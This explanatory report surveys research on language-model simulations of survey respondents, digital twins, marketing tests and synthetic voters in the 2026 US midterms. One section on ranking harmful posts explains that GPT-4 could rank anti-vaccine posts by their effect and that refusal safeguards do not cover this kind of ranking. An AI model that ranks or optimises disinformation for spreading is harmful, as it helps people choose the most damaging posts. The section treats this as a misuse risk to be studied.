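GPT-4 predicted effects broadly well across demographic groups, but Bickley notes some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. Pew, by contrast, found its digital twins especially error-prone for Republicans. These results are compatible because a model can misjudge how many Republicans support a policy and still predict how much a message changes their support, if its bias is similar with and without the message.

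Part of the advantage for white samples could come from the human data. White participants are the largest racial group in a representative American sample, so experiments measure effects on them more precisely. Noise in the measured effects lowers the correlation even for a perfect model. Differences in sample size can't explain much of a gap between Republicans and Democrats, who are present in similar numbers.

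Microtargeting depends on something that accuracy within each group does not establish. Consider a model that ignores the persona prompt altogether and predicts the same effects for young and old:

| Message | True effect, young | True effect, old | True difference | Prediction for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | +1 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | −2 | 7.0 |
| D | 8 | 7 | +1 | 7.5 |

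The model's correlation with the true effects is 0.97 among both the young and the old, so a report on accuracy by group would show excellent and equal results, even though the model predicts no difference between the groups for any message. A campaign that followed the model would send D to everyone. If the groups are equally large, this would gain 7.5 points, while sending D to the young and C to the old would gain 8.

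The results by group in the *Nature* study are therefore good news for a public-health agency that wants one message to work for everybody, but they provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 can choose different messages for different groups. A test of that ability would compare the predicted differences between groups with the measured ones. The natural baseline is to assume that a message has the same effect on every group. Ratto used the equivalent baseline for opinions, and leading models performed worse than that baseline.

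Such a test needs far more participants than a test of effects. The 70 experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each. If half of them see a message and half don't, the 95% margin of error on the effect is a little under 0.10 standard deviations. If the same people are split into two equal groups, the margin on the difference between the groups' effects doubles to about 0.19, which is too wide to reliably detect a true difference of 0.05. If differences of about that size are typical across the archive, even a model that predicted every one of them perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.46 with the measured differences. A tester would therefore have to correct for noise before concluding from a low correlation that the model had failed.

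There is some evidence on *interactions*, cases in which one factor changes the effect of another. Cui, Li and Zhou simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, the simulation recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. These interactions need not involve demographic groups. For example, a message might work better when it comes from a doctor than from a politician. Still, the drop suggests that success with average effects may not carry over to the comparisons that targeting requires.

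The climate experiments that Shao and colleagues simulated gave a more favourable result. A message telling people that most others support climate action should raise beliefs most among those who had underestimated that support. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced the direction of this pattern. But its persona prompts contained each participant's earlier answers, so the model could compare what that person had believed with the figure in the message. A persona prompt that gives only age, party and income lacks this information.

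A model given only demographic facts may rely on stereotypes. In Pew's test, synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups' opinions. If a model does the same with reactions to messages, its predictions will favor targeting where one message would work just as well. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a simulation can correctly predict that people take more risks on average when a choice is described in terms of losses, but fail to predict who is most sensitive to that wording. A 2023 experiment directly tested whether choosing messages by group changes more minds.

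### Ranking harmful posts

The *Nature* team also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They found that it could rank existing posts by how much they lowered willingness.

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for harmful content, and a model may well refuse to write a message against vaccination. That safeguard applies to what the model produces. When a model ranks harmful messages that somebody else wrote, it produces only an estimate of how people would react, which is harmless to read and looks like the output of any other survey simulation. The harm comes later, when somebody uses the ranking to decide which post to spread.

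Refusing all such requests would also block legitimate uses. A health agency, for example, could use the same ranking to decide which false claims to answer first. A single request may not show who is asking or what they will do with the result. Bickley concludes that safeguards have to go beyond blocking obviously harmful prompts and may need to cover the ranking, optimising and targeting of harmful persuasion. The model's overestimation of effects doesn't prevent misuse, because someone looking for the most damaging post needs only the ranking, which is what the model predicts best.

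The test demonstrates a limited danger. It measured whether people said they intended to be vaccinated, not whether they went on to do it. Ranking posts also doesn't give anyone an audience, and people who spread such posts can already see which ones attract attention. A model lets them guess a post's effect with little effort before publishing it.

### Training on past experiments

GPT-4 made its predictions without special training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training on human responses helps. They built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments with openly available data. Ordinary surveys can teach a model which groups hold which views. Experiments can also teach it how messages change people's answers, because they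 include responses from people who saw different messages.

How the researchers divide such data affects what a good result means. A model trained on half of an experiment's participants and tested on the other half has in effect already been trained on the result. Predicting a new condition in a familiar experiment is harder, and predicting an entirely new experiment is harder still. Kolluri and colleagues found that, on studies not used in training, their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distribution of human responses 36% more closely than the same model without the extra training. This is the figure that matters to a campaign with a new message, because that message would also be absent from the training data.

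A model that predicts people's responses more accurately does not necessarily predict a message's effect more accurately. The rent message raises support from 40% to 46%. If one model predicts 55% without the message and 61% with it, it misses both responses by 15 points but gets the 6-point effect exactly right. If another model predicts 43% in both conditions, it misses by only 3 points each time but predicts no effect. Evaluating a trained model therefore requires checking its accuracy on effects as well as on responses.

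PHORECAST, a dataset of people's reactions to public-health messages, extends this kind of training to a subject in which reactions vary widely. Developers can use it to check predictions against how individuals responded to a health campaign's material. Here too, predicting that a person will dislike a poster is different from predicting that the poster will change their behavior.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

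*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two strategies for getting valid estimates of human effects from simulations. One is to improve the prompts or the model until its answers can pass for human ones. The other is to measure the simulation's bias on a sample of real people and subtract it, which doesn't require the simulation to be right. Statisticians call a common form of this second strategy *prediction-powered inference*.

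Suppose a company simulates a whole population and finds that 60% support a policy. It then puts the question to 200 real people, chosen at random, and also simulates those same 200. The simulation gives 61% for them, but only 52% of them express support. The simulation is therefore 9 points too high where the company can check it, and the company corrects the overall figure by that amount:

corrected estimate = 60% + (52% − 61%) = 51%

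The benefit is a smaller standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the 200 human answers alone, it is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 points. For the corrected estimate, it depends on how much the gap between the real and simulated answer varies from person to person. If that gap has a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ √200, or about 2.8 points, assuming the simulated population is so large that it adds almost no chance error. Without the simulation, the company would have needed about 312 human answers to get the same precision, or around 112 more interviews.

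If the simulation gives a plain yes or no for each person, that standard deviation of 0.4 means that it gets about 83% of individuals right. At about 74% the correction has no benefit, and below that it makes the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. The method depends on predicting which individuals say yes, so getting the overall percentage right is not enough.

A more cautious version gives the simulation a weight between 0 and 1:

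corrected estimate = 52% + weight × (60% − 61%)

A weight of 1 gives 51%, as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation and gives 52%. The tester can estimate the best weight from the human sample, so a poor simulation gets little weight. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved an estimate from a human sample that overrepresented certain groups. The gain depends on the question and the model.

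The same idea works for treatment effects. Randomised experiments are costly and often leave much uncertainty, so De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, combine them with model predictions. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several such methods improve precision, including one that tunes the correction separately for each condition. Their software helps researchers choose a method and divide a budget between human participants and simulated answers.

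A small sample gives only a rough estimate of an effect, though. Suppose the company recruits 400 people, shows the message to half of them, and the gap again has a standard deviation of 0.4 in each condition. The simulation predicts an effect of 12 points in the population and 11 among the participants, whose real answers show an effect of 5. The corrected effect is 12 + (5 − 11), or 6 points. Its standard error is 4 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points and the company can't rule out that the message has no effect.

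If the company tests whether the message moves young people more than older people, with 200 participants in each group, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 16 points. Narrowing it to 4 points would take about 6,100 participants with the simulation and about 9,600 without it.

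## Marketing tests with purchase intent, headlines and digital twins

Before launching a product, a company usually shows a description of it to a few hundred people and asks how likely they are to buy it, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Marketers call the answer *purchase intent* and use it to decide which product ideas to develop. Synthetic respondents use this scale badly. When researchers at the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always gave a 3, while most real participants had chosen 4 or 5.

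### Turning words into ratings

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) proposes *semantic-similarity rating*, which has the model answer in words and then converts the answer into a rating. A persona prompt gives the model the traits of a real participant, such as age, gender, income and region. The model receives the same slide as the participant and writes a short reply when asked how likely it is to buy the product. An *embedding model* then turns the reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

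The researchers wrote five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and embedded those too. They measure how similar the reply is to each statement, subtract the lowest of the five similarities, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

share for a rating = (its similarity − lowest similarity) ÷ (sum of these differences for all five ratings)

With invented similarities for a reply such as "I'd probably buy it", the calculation looks like this:

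| Rating | Similarity | After subtracting the lowest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 32% |

The reply counts mostly as a 4 or a 5, with an average of 3.96. Without the subtraction, the shares would range only from 15% to 25%, because even opposite statements about buying something are more similar to each other than to most other sentences. The researchers average the result over six sets of reference statements so that it depends less on any one wording.

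### What 90% of test-retest reliability means

Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys, each about a different concept for a personal-care product. Each survey had 150 to 400 American participants, 9,300 in all. The products' average ratings were all close to 4.0, so chance partly determined how the products ranked. To measure how much, the researchers randomly split each survey's participants in half 2,000 times and calculated how well the products' averages in one half correlated with those in the other. They then divided the correlation between synthetic and human averages by this figure, which gave 90% for GPT-4o.

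The raw correlation was 0.72, which would put about 76% of pairs of products in the same order as the human surveys did. The 90% score is therefore not the share of answers that were right. A simulation can also score above 100%, although the researchers describe 100% as the maximum. The benchmark is in effect a repeat of the survey with half as many people. Each half contains sampling error, while a tester can average a simulation until it has almost none. If the two halves correlate at 0.64, a perfect prediction would correlate with either half at √0.64, or 0.80, and would score 0.80/0.64, or 125%.

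The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. The similarity figures in this table measure how closely each method's distribution of ratings matched the human distribution, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | GPT-4o, share of retest correlation | GPT-4o, similarity | Gemini 2.0 Flash, share of retest correlation | Gemini 2.0 Flash, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
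| Model writes a reply, then rates it | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Semantic-similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

The clearest benefit of semantic similarity is a realistic spread of ratings, while its benefit for ranking products is less consistent. With Gemini, letting the model rate its own reply worked just as well. When GPT-4o saw only the written description instead of the slide, asking for a number scored 89.6% and semantic similarity scored 82.5%.

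A realistic distribution of ratings is weak evidence that a simulation can distinguish good products from bad ones. When the researchers removed all demographic details from Gemini's prompts, its distribution matched the human one even better, at 0.91. But the ranking score fell from 92% to 50% with the best set of reference statements, and to about 16% with the average of all six sets. Most people gave most products a 4 or a 5, so a model that rates every product highly reproduces the distribution.

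The models reproduced some demographic differences better than others. Real middle-aged participants were keener to buy than younger and older ones. GPT-4o reproduced this pattern, while Gemini missed the drop among older people. Both models correctly gave lower ratings for people with money problems. They did worse on gender and region, though these made little difference to the real answers. The researchers list ethnicity, which only nine surveys recorded, among the traits whose effects the models did not consistently reproduce, and they advise caution with any analysis of subgroups.

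Both employers have a commercial interest in the method, but the researchers published their code and disclosed a serious limitation. They adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the 90% is not an out-of-sample result, and the method could perform worse on new products. In 69 test cases, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that reference statements in natural language were 29 percentage points more accurate than formal ones.

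Maier and colleagues also present the synthetic replies as a source of feedback because they are much more detailed than the few words people usually type, but the extra detail does not make them a better guide to why people buy. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings. The women's explanations helped predict purchase intent. Simulated explanations sounded plausible but often repeated the product description instead of identifying what had attracted or put off the participant.

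Synthetic respondents can also make different choices from real people. For *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used language models to rerun 29 tests in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs, mostly for websites and apps. GPT-4.1 picked people's favourite in 53% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The researchers are linked to UXtweak, a platform for research with real users, so they have a commercial interest in synthetic respondents performing poorly.

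### Personas against a generic reader

Saying you would buy something is different from buying it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that most tests of synthetic respondents compare their answers with human answers, and that this comparison cannot show whether a simulation predicts what people do.

Researchers can check predictions about headlines against real behaviour because websites record clicks. The media site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to different visitors, and the results are now in a public archive. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used 190 of these tests that had a clear winner, and had two models score how likely a reader was to click each headline. One method took three scores from each of ten personas, which were loosely based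 on the demographics of American social-media users. The other took 30 scores for a generic reader, the same number in total.

With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the generic reader picked the winning headline in 54.8% of tests, compared with 39.1% for the panel. With GPT-4.1, it did so in 61.7%, compared with 42.0%. The panel's ranking of all the headlines in a test had almost no relation to the actual ranking. Upworthy had trouble assigning headlines at random for part of 2013 and early 2014, but without the tests from that period, the generic reader was still 11 and 22 points ahead with the two models.

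In a supplementary comparison on Reddit post titles, the panel picked the best title more often, 40.3% of the time against 30.2%. This evidence is weaker because the titles were not randomly assigned and the outcome was the share of positive votes, which also depends on when and where a post appears. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate reactions to advertising copy, though it is unclear whether a result against personas serves that interest.

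Personas thus worsened the ranking of headlines, although demographic details improved the ranking of personal-care products. One possible reason is that Maier and colleagues copied the traits of each survey's respondents, whereas Maiorano used the same ten personas throughout and did not match them to Upworthy's readers. The study did not isolate the cause.

Upworthy also needed only one headline for everybody, so only the average reaction mattered. A panel could add predictions of which headline works best for which readers, but the archive cannot be used to test this because it contains no information about individual readers. A buyer can still ask any vendor of persona panels to run the same model without the personas and show that the personas improve its predictions.

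### Training on clicks

A developer can also train a model on what audiences did, rather than describe the audience to it. Jung and An (2026), who work for the company Sigmine, tried this with clicks on Upworthy headlines in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which of two headlines for the same article it would click. It chose the more popular one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on click records from before October 2014, it chose correctly in 86.5% of 2,892 pairs from later tests.

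A larger model did not make up for the lack of training. Without this training, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time, while a version of Qwen with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training. Even a simple statistical classifier trained on the same data did slightly better than Opus, at about 75%.

This is partly because some headlines sound more appealing than they are. On Upworthy, headlines with a question mark tended to get fewer clicks than their rivals, but the untrained Qwen favored them. In one test, 1.20% of visitors clicked "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree," and 0.27% clicked a headline about Batman that ended with "What gives?" The untrained Qwen and Opus both chose the Batman headline, but the trained model chose correctly.

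The 86.5% applies to pairs whose click rates clearly differed. The trained model picked the best headline in a whole test, which had about four candidates on average, 46% of the time. All the data come from one publisher between 2013 and 2015, and tastes in headlines have probably changed since.

Training also improved predictions of some kinds of behaviour but not others. In predicting likes on 200 new short videos, the trained model was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for an untrained Claude Sonnet. Training gave no advantage in predicting which news story a person would click when both models had that person's reading history, and no model predicted how long people watched a video much better than chance.

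The news test is the closest of these to microtargeting. Adding a reader's history raised the hit rate by about nine points for both the trained and untrained models. That record of past behaviour is very different from the age, income and party in a typical persona prompt. The headline model has neither kind of information, so it predicts what an audience will click on average, and a company cannot use it to choose which readers to send a headline to.

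### Digital twins of individual people

Digital twins are supposed to supply the missing detail about individuals. An early test of Twin-2K-500, the public dataset for building them, was encouraging. The twins were 72% accurate on questions they had not seen, or 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers when asked again.

Olivier Toubia, who led that project, later took part in a much harder test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025). The researchers ran 19 new preregistered studies with a total of 1,784 people from the dataset, measuring 164 outcomes on topics from luxury goods and online privacy to hiring algorithms. They then put the same questions to each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

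| What the prompt said about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| *Random answers, no model* | *0.629* | *0.00* |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so missing by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Random answers score 0.63, so figures such as 72% are less impressive than they look. Predictions based on the full set of answers were only 0.002 more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

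The correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and using the full set of answers raised it. But with a correlation of 0.20, a firm that used twins to predict which of two customers is keener on a product would be right only about 56% of the time. The twins' estimates of a whole sample's average answer were typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers calculate is roughly as imprecise as asking ten people.

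Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The second is *stereotyping*. The twins' answers were closer still to those of personas built only from demographic facts, which suggests that most of the other information went unused. The third is *representation bias*. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

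*Ideological bias* is the fourth distortion. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The twins also rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive, so a company that used them to test a new form of tracking could underestimate its customers' objections.

The fifth, *hyper-rationality*, matters for pricing. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly, such as those on fees and surcharges, when real consumers did not. They also failed to reproduce the *attraction effect*, in which adding an inferior version of a product makes the original more popular. Some companies design their price lists around this effect. Twins showed a strong preference for default options in a famous experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that they had learned the published result and not the human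 habit behind it.

Better models may not be enough to fix this. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.23. They also trained a conventional machine-learning model on human answers to each new question. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, so the twins save some work. But even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of what people will say about a new topic apparently can't be predicted from their 500 answers on other topics.

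Park and colleagues applied the same five benchmarks to simulations built from richer self-reports and got better results. Their simulations agreed more with the participants than with the underlying model, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. When they used only a short persona description, the stereotyping returned. Richer descriptions may therefore help, but two-hour interviews cost far more than a list of demographic facts. Peng and colleagues also report that a startup based on Park's earlier work has raised $100 million, so there is money at stake.

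### Advertisements written by a model

Marketers can also use a model to write the advertisement. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tested this on people, both using advertisements for a fictional phone.

The first study tested personalised advertisements. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line advertisements for people high in openness to new experiences and for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. The researchers took human-written equivalents from an earlier study. Each of 400 participants rated one advertisement, chose a favourite from all four, and then took a personality test. Participants chose the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time and the human-written ones 48.9% of the time, effectively a tie.

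People high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the model's openness advertisement, compared with 3.69 among other people who saw it. The researchers interpret this as a benefit of matching, but both groups saw the same advertisement, and people who like new things may be keener on any new phone. People high in neuroticism gave the advertisement written for them slightly lower ratings than others did, which fits the same kind of explanation, since worriers may be warier of advertising in general.

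The second study involved no personalisation. The researchers made advertisements around four general techniques, using newer language models for the text and an image generator for the pictures. They showed 800 people one AI-generated and one human-made advertisement side by side, and 59.1% preferred the AI-generated one. That share was 63.0% for appeals to authority, 62.5% for appeals to popularity and 59.5% for appeals to reason. For claims of scarcity, such as limited-time offers, it was 51.5%, not significantly different from an even split.

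This advantage was larger than in the first study and required no data on the recipients. It can't be credited to the writing alone, because the pictures differed too, and many participants mentioned the colours or how well the image suited the text. With 200 people per pair, the study shows quite precisely which of two advertisements people liked more, but it tested only four pairs, which is few for a general conclusion about AI and human advertisers.

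Neither study measured how much personalisation adds to a well-made advertisement. That would take an experiment in which the same model writes both a general advertisement and tailored ones. Without that comparison, a company that switches to a better writer and to personalised messages at the same time could easily credit personalisation for an improvement that came from the writing. Both studies also recorded only what participants said they preferred or intended to buy.

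### Discarding weak ideas

Maier and colleagues suggest using synthetic consumers to screen ideas early and saving human panels for the most promising ones. Suppose a company has 20 product ideas and the simulated ratings correlate at 0.72 with those from a human survey. If both sets of ratings are roughly bell-shaped and the company discards the half with the lowest simulated ratings, it has about a 95% chance of keeping the idea that would rate highest in the human survey. If it simply launches the idea with the highest simulated rating, it has only about a one-in-three chance of choosing that idea. Both chances are lower if the correlation is weaker for new products.

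To estimate how many people will buy a product, a simulation has to get the absolute level of demand right, and simulations are poor at this. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 overestimated what people would pay for a laptop's built-in projector by a factor of about three. Further training reduced the error, and GPT-4o's estimates were similar to people's, so newer models may do better on some products.

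*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept weighing the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulations were least faithful for customers who did not buy, and a sales forecast depends on how many such customers there are.

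Simulations are also a risky source on small groups of customers. Reweighting a panel doesn't correct its answers, and a correction that improves estimates for the whole population can make those for a group within it worse. In one case that Tigre and Souto cite, researchers used prediction-powered inference to correct a simulation for the population as a whole. The bias in the estimates for non-Hispanic white people fell by 44.7%, while the bias for women rose by 58.5%.

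A company that wants to know what a small group thinks therefore needs answers from that group, but those answers can still be misleading if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's opinions affected whether they responded, as when dissatisfied customers ignore the invitation. In these simulations, the 95% confidence intervals from their correction contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

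## Synthetic voters in the 2026 US midterm elections

Political campaigns have begun to use the same simulations as consumer brands. One supplier is Aaru, an American company that three teenagers founded in March 2024. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch* (Roytburg, 2026) lists McDonald's, Bayer and the accountancy firm EY among Aaru's clients. Before the November 2026 midterms, Republican strategists used Aaru to ask simulated voters questions such as what they thought of a candidate or of how President Trump was handling an issue. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that the platform can also test campaign advertisements by predicting how voters may respond.

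Republicans also used MiroFish, which forecasts how events will change opinion. An operative can load polls and news stories into it and ask how voters would react if, for example, the war with Iran ended. Forecasts based on polls still depend on interviews with real people.

Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it reproduces the mix of voters in an area well and is much faster and cheaper than polling. The claims about speed and cost are easy to believe, but the right mix of simulated people can still give the wrong answers. One strategist called another tool, EyesOver, "crazy accurate", but EyesOver looks for trends in real social media activity and doesn't simulate anyone.

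Democrats were more cautious. Many of their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, and the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones said they used AI daily at work. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many consultants polled simulated voters.

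### How Aaru builds its voters

Aaru's description of its method has changed. In 2024 it used census and other demographic data to create thousands of simulated voters, each with hundreds of personality traits. It then gave each one the news that such a person might read and asked how they would vote, according to *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024). By June 2026, co-founder Ned Koh was saying in *What if AI knew you better than you* (Le, 2026) that Aaru builds its own models and trains them on what people do instead of what they say, with vote counts replacing polls, and clicks and sales replacing surveys. Its other data include voter files, health data and anonymised credit card purchases.

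Aaru's *How a simulation works* explains that the company builds a population by finding traits that go together, such as being a 32-year-old woman and being out of paid work to care for children, and then drawing complete profiles from those patterns. This avoids the odd combinations that drawing each trait separately can produce. The company trains its models on individual behaviour and population totals at the same time, because a model can fit one and miss the other. Aaru doesn't claim to predict what any single person will do. Koh would not tell Roytburg how the models are built or how they reduce partisan bias, so outsiders can't check either.

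Elections are hard to model for a company that trains only on behaviour, because the ballot is secret. A voter file shows who voted and, in many states, their registered party, but not whom they voted for. Vote counts exist only for whole precincts or larger areas. Suppose a precinct is half young and half old, and its vote splits evenly between two candidates. Both age groups may have split evenly, or 80% of the young may have backed one candidate and 80% of the old the other. Comparing precincts with different age mixes helps, but only if young people vote in similar ways wherever they live. Pollsters ask people how they voted, but Aaru says it avoids that kind of data.

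### Forecasts in earlier elections

The day before the 2024 presidential election, Aaru published forecasts based on a thousand or more simulated voters in each key state. It gave Donald Trump a 73.3% chance of winning Arizona, 62.1% in North Carolina and 61.8% in Georgia. It made Kamala Harris the favourite in Michigan (63.3%), Nevada (53.4%), Pennsylvania (52.4%) and Wisconsin (50.9%). Trump won all seven states. In three Senate races, Aaru was right about Montana and Nebraska but narrowly favoured Sherrod Brown in Ohio, where he lost.

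The *Brier score*, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Aaru scored 0.226 on the seven states, while a forecast of 50% for each candidate in every state would have scored 0.25.

In Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink said that the company's forecast was within the margin of error. Fink has a point, since a narrow miss in a close election is weak evidence of a bad method, and prominent human forecasters had also given Harris slightly better odds. But a result that close also gives little support to Fink's claim that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling.

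Other claims of accuracy are each based on a single race. AIM Research's *Are AI Bots the New Voters?*, a trade article, says Aaru accurately forecast the 2024 primary in which George Latimer unseated the New York congressman Jamaal Bowman. Roytburg reports that Aaru simulated the nearly 2 million people who voted in New York City's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. That figure is closer to turnout in the November 2025 general election, since about 1.1 million people voted in the Democratic primary that June. Roytburg doesn't say whether Aaru published the forecast before the vote.

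An error of 2,000 votes in 2 million is 0.1 percentage points. A forecaster whose errors are typically about 4 points will come that close about once in 50 attempts. To tell skill from luck, a campaign would need the full list of Aaru's forecasts, with proof that each was made before the result.

The check that Aaru describes in most detail concerns wealth management rather than politics. EY gave Aaru the questions from a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors and the respondents' profiles, but not their answers. Aaru's results had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the survey's. Koh argues that the simulation was also closer to reality than the survey. In the survey, 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%. Aaru's simulation gave about 40%, which is still 10 to 20 points too high, and this comparison covers only one of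 53 questions.

### A test on votes that nobody had cast yet

Most tests of simulated voters use past elections, whose results may be in the model's training data. *Predicting Political Outcomes* (dbarkhuff) tests a forecasting system on 17 past congressional primaries in New York as though the model had no data on them. But a model can't ignore what it learned in training just because it is told to, and its training data may reveal who won in many ways, including through articles about what the winner did later. An *out-of-sample test* avoids this problem by using results that didn't exist when the model made its predictions.

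Verasight published such a test on 18 November 2026, covering 14 competitive Senate races. It began with a table of 21 million combinations of traits, each with an estimate of how many people have that combination. It adjusted this table to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures on how many people identify with each party. Then it drew 1,000 personas for each state and used GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. It finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day.

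| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| *Error that remains without the lean* | *6.0 points* | *5.1 points* |
| Winners called, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two parties' shares, so a miss of 8.3 points on the margin means each party's share was off by about 4 points. The third row follows from the first two, because the squared error is the average lean squared, plus the variation around it. Nearly two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods comes from the synthetic voters' larger lean.

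A late swing towards the Democrats could explain part of both leans, but not why the synthetic voters leaned 1.9 points further, since both sets of forecasts date from the same day. One possible reason is that Verasight matched its personas to the 2024 electorate. If some Trump voters had since changed their minds, a pollster could find out by asking them, but the model had to infer it from a description of their traits.

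Fourteen races are too few to establish how much worse the synthetic voters were. They called one fewer winner than the polls, and a single close race could reverse that. If two equally accurate methods made independent errors in 14 races, their root-mean-square errors would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. This is a rough guide because both methods forecast the same races, and errors within one election year tend to go in the same direction. Verasight also used preliminary returns from 5 November, so the final counts may change the figures slightly. The test gives no sign that synthetic voters can match polls, but it doesn't prove that they are always worse.

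Some of the model's accuracy must come from the 2024 results, because Verasight built them into its personas and most states vote much as they did last time. Comparing the model with a forecast that repeats each state's 2024 margin would show how much GPT-6 added.

Verasight built the simulation it tested, and it sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations fail. The result is easier to trust because Verasight described its method publicly and froze its forecasts. But the test covers only Verasight's system. Aaru trains different models on different data and could have done better or worse.

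### Errors among the voters whom campaigns most want to reach

Verasight also compared its estimates for groups with those of the CNN Voter Poll. The synthetic voters reproduced the direction of most divides between groups, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size, as would be expected from averaging a model's hedged probabilities.

The simulation's largest errors were among young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A persona prompt that names a party provides most of the information needed to predict a vote. Without a party or voting history, the model has to rely on much weaker clues. These are also the voters a campaign would most want to study, because campaigns spend much of their money on people who might switch sides or stay at home.

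### A forecast that leaned the other way

A student-led team at the University of Amsterdam, working with Raymond Duch of Oxford, tried to make simulated voters more realistic. In *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), they gave each persona a biography and memories of major events, and gave some personas news to read. Each persona reasons in several stages, modelled on research into how people answer surveys, before answering questions about turnout and candidates. The team simulated one week of polling for the 2026 House elections and weighted the answers to represent each district and the country.

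Democrats led by 18.7 points among the simulated voters, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The extra detail in the personas had correctly moved the estimate towards the Democrats, judging by the polls, but overshot the polling average by 10 points. It therefore brought the estimate closer to the polls only if the plain demographic personas had put the Republicans ahead by more than 1.3 points. Personas that read the news produced a larger Democratic lead than those that didn't, though the uncertainty was substantial.

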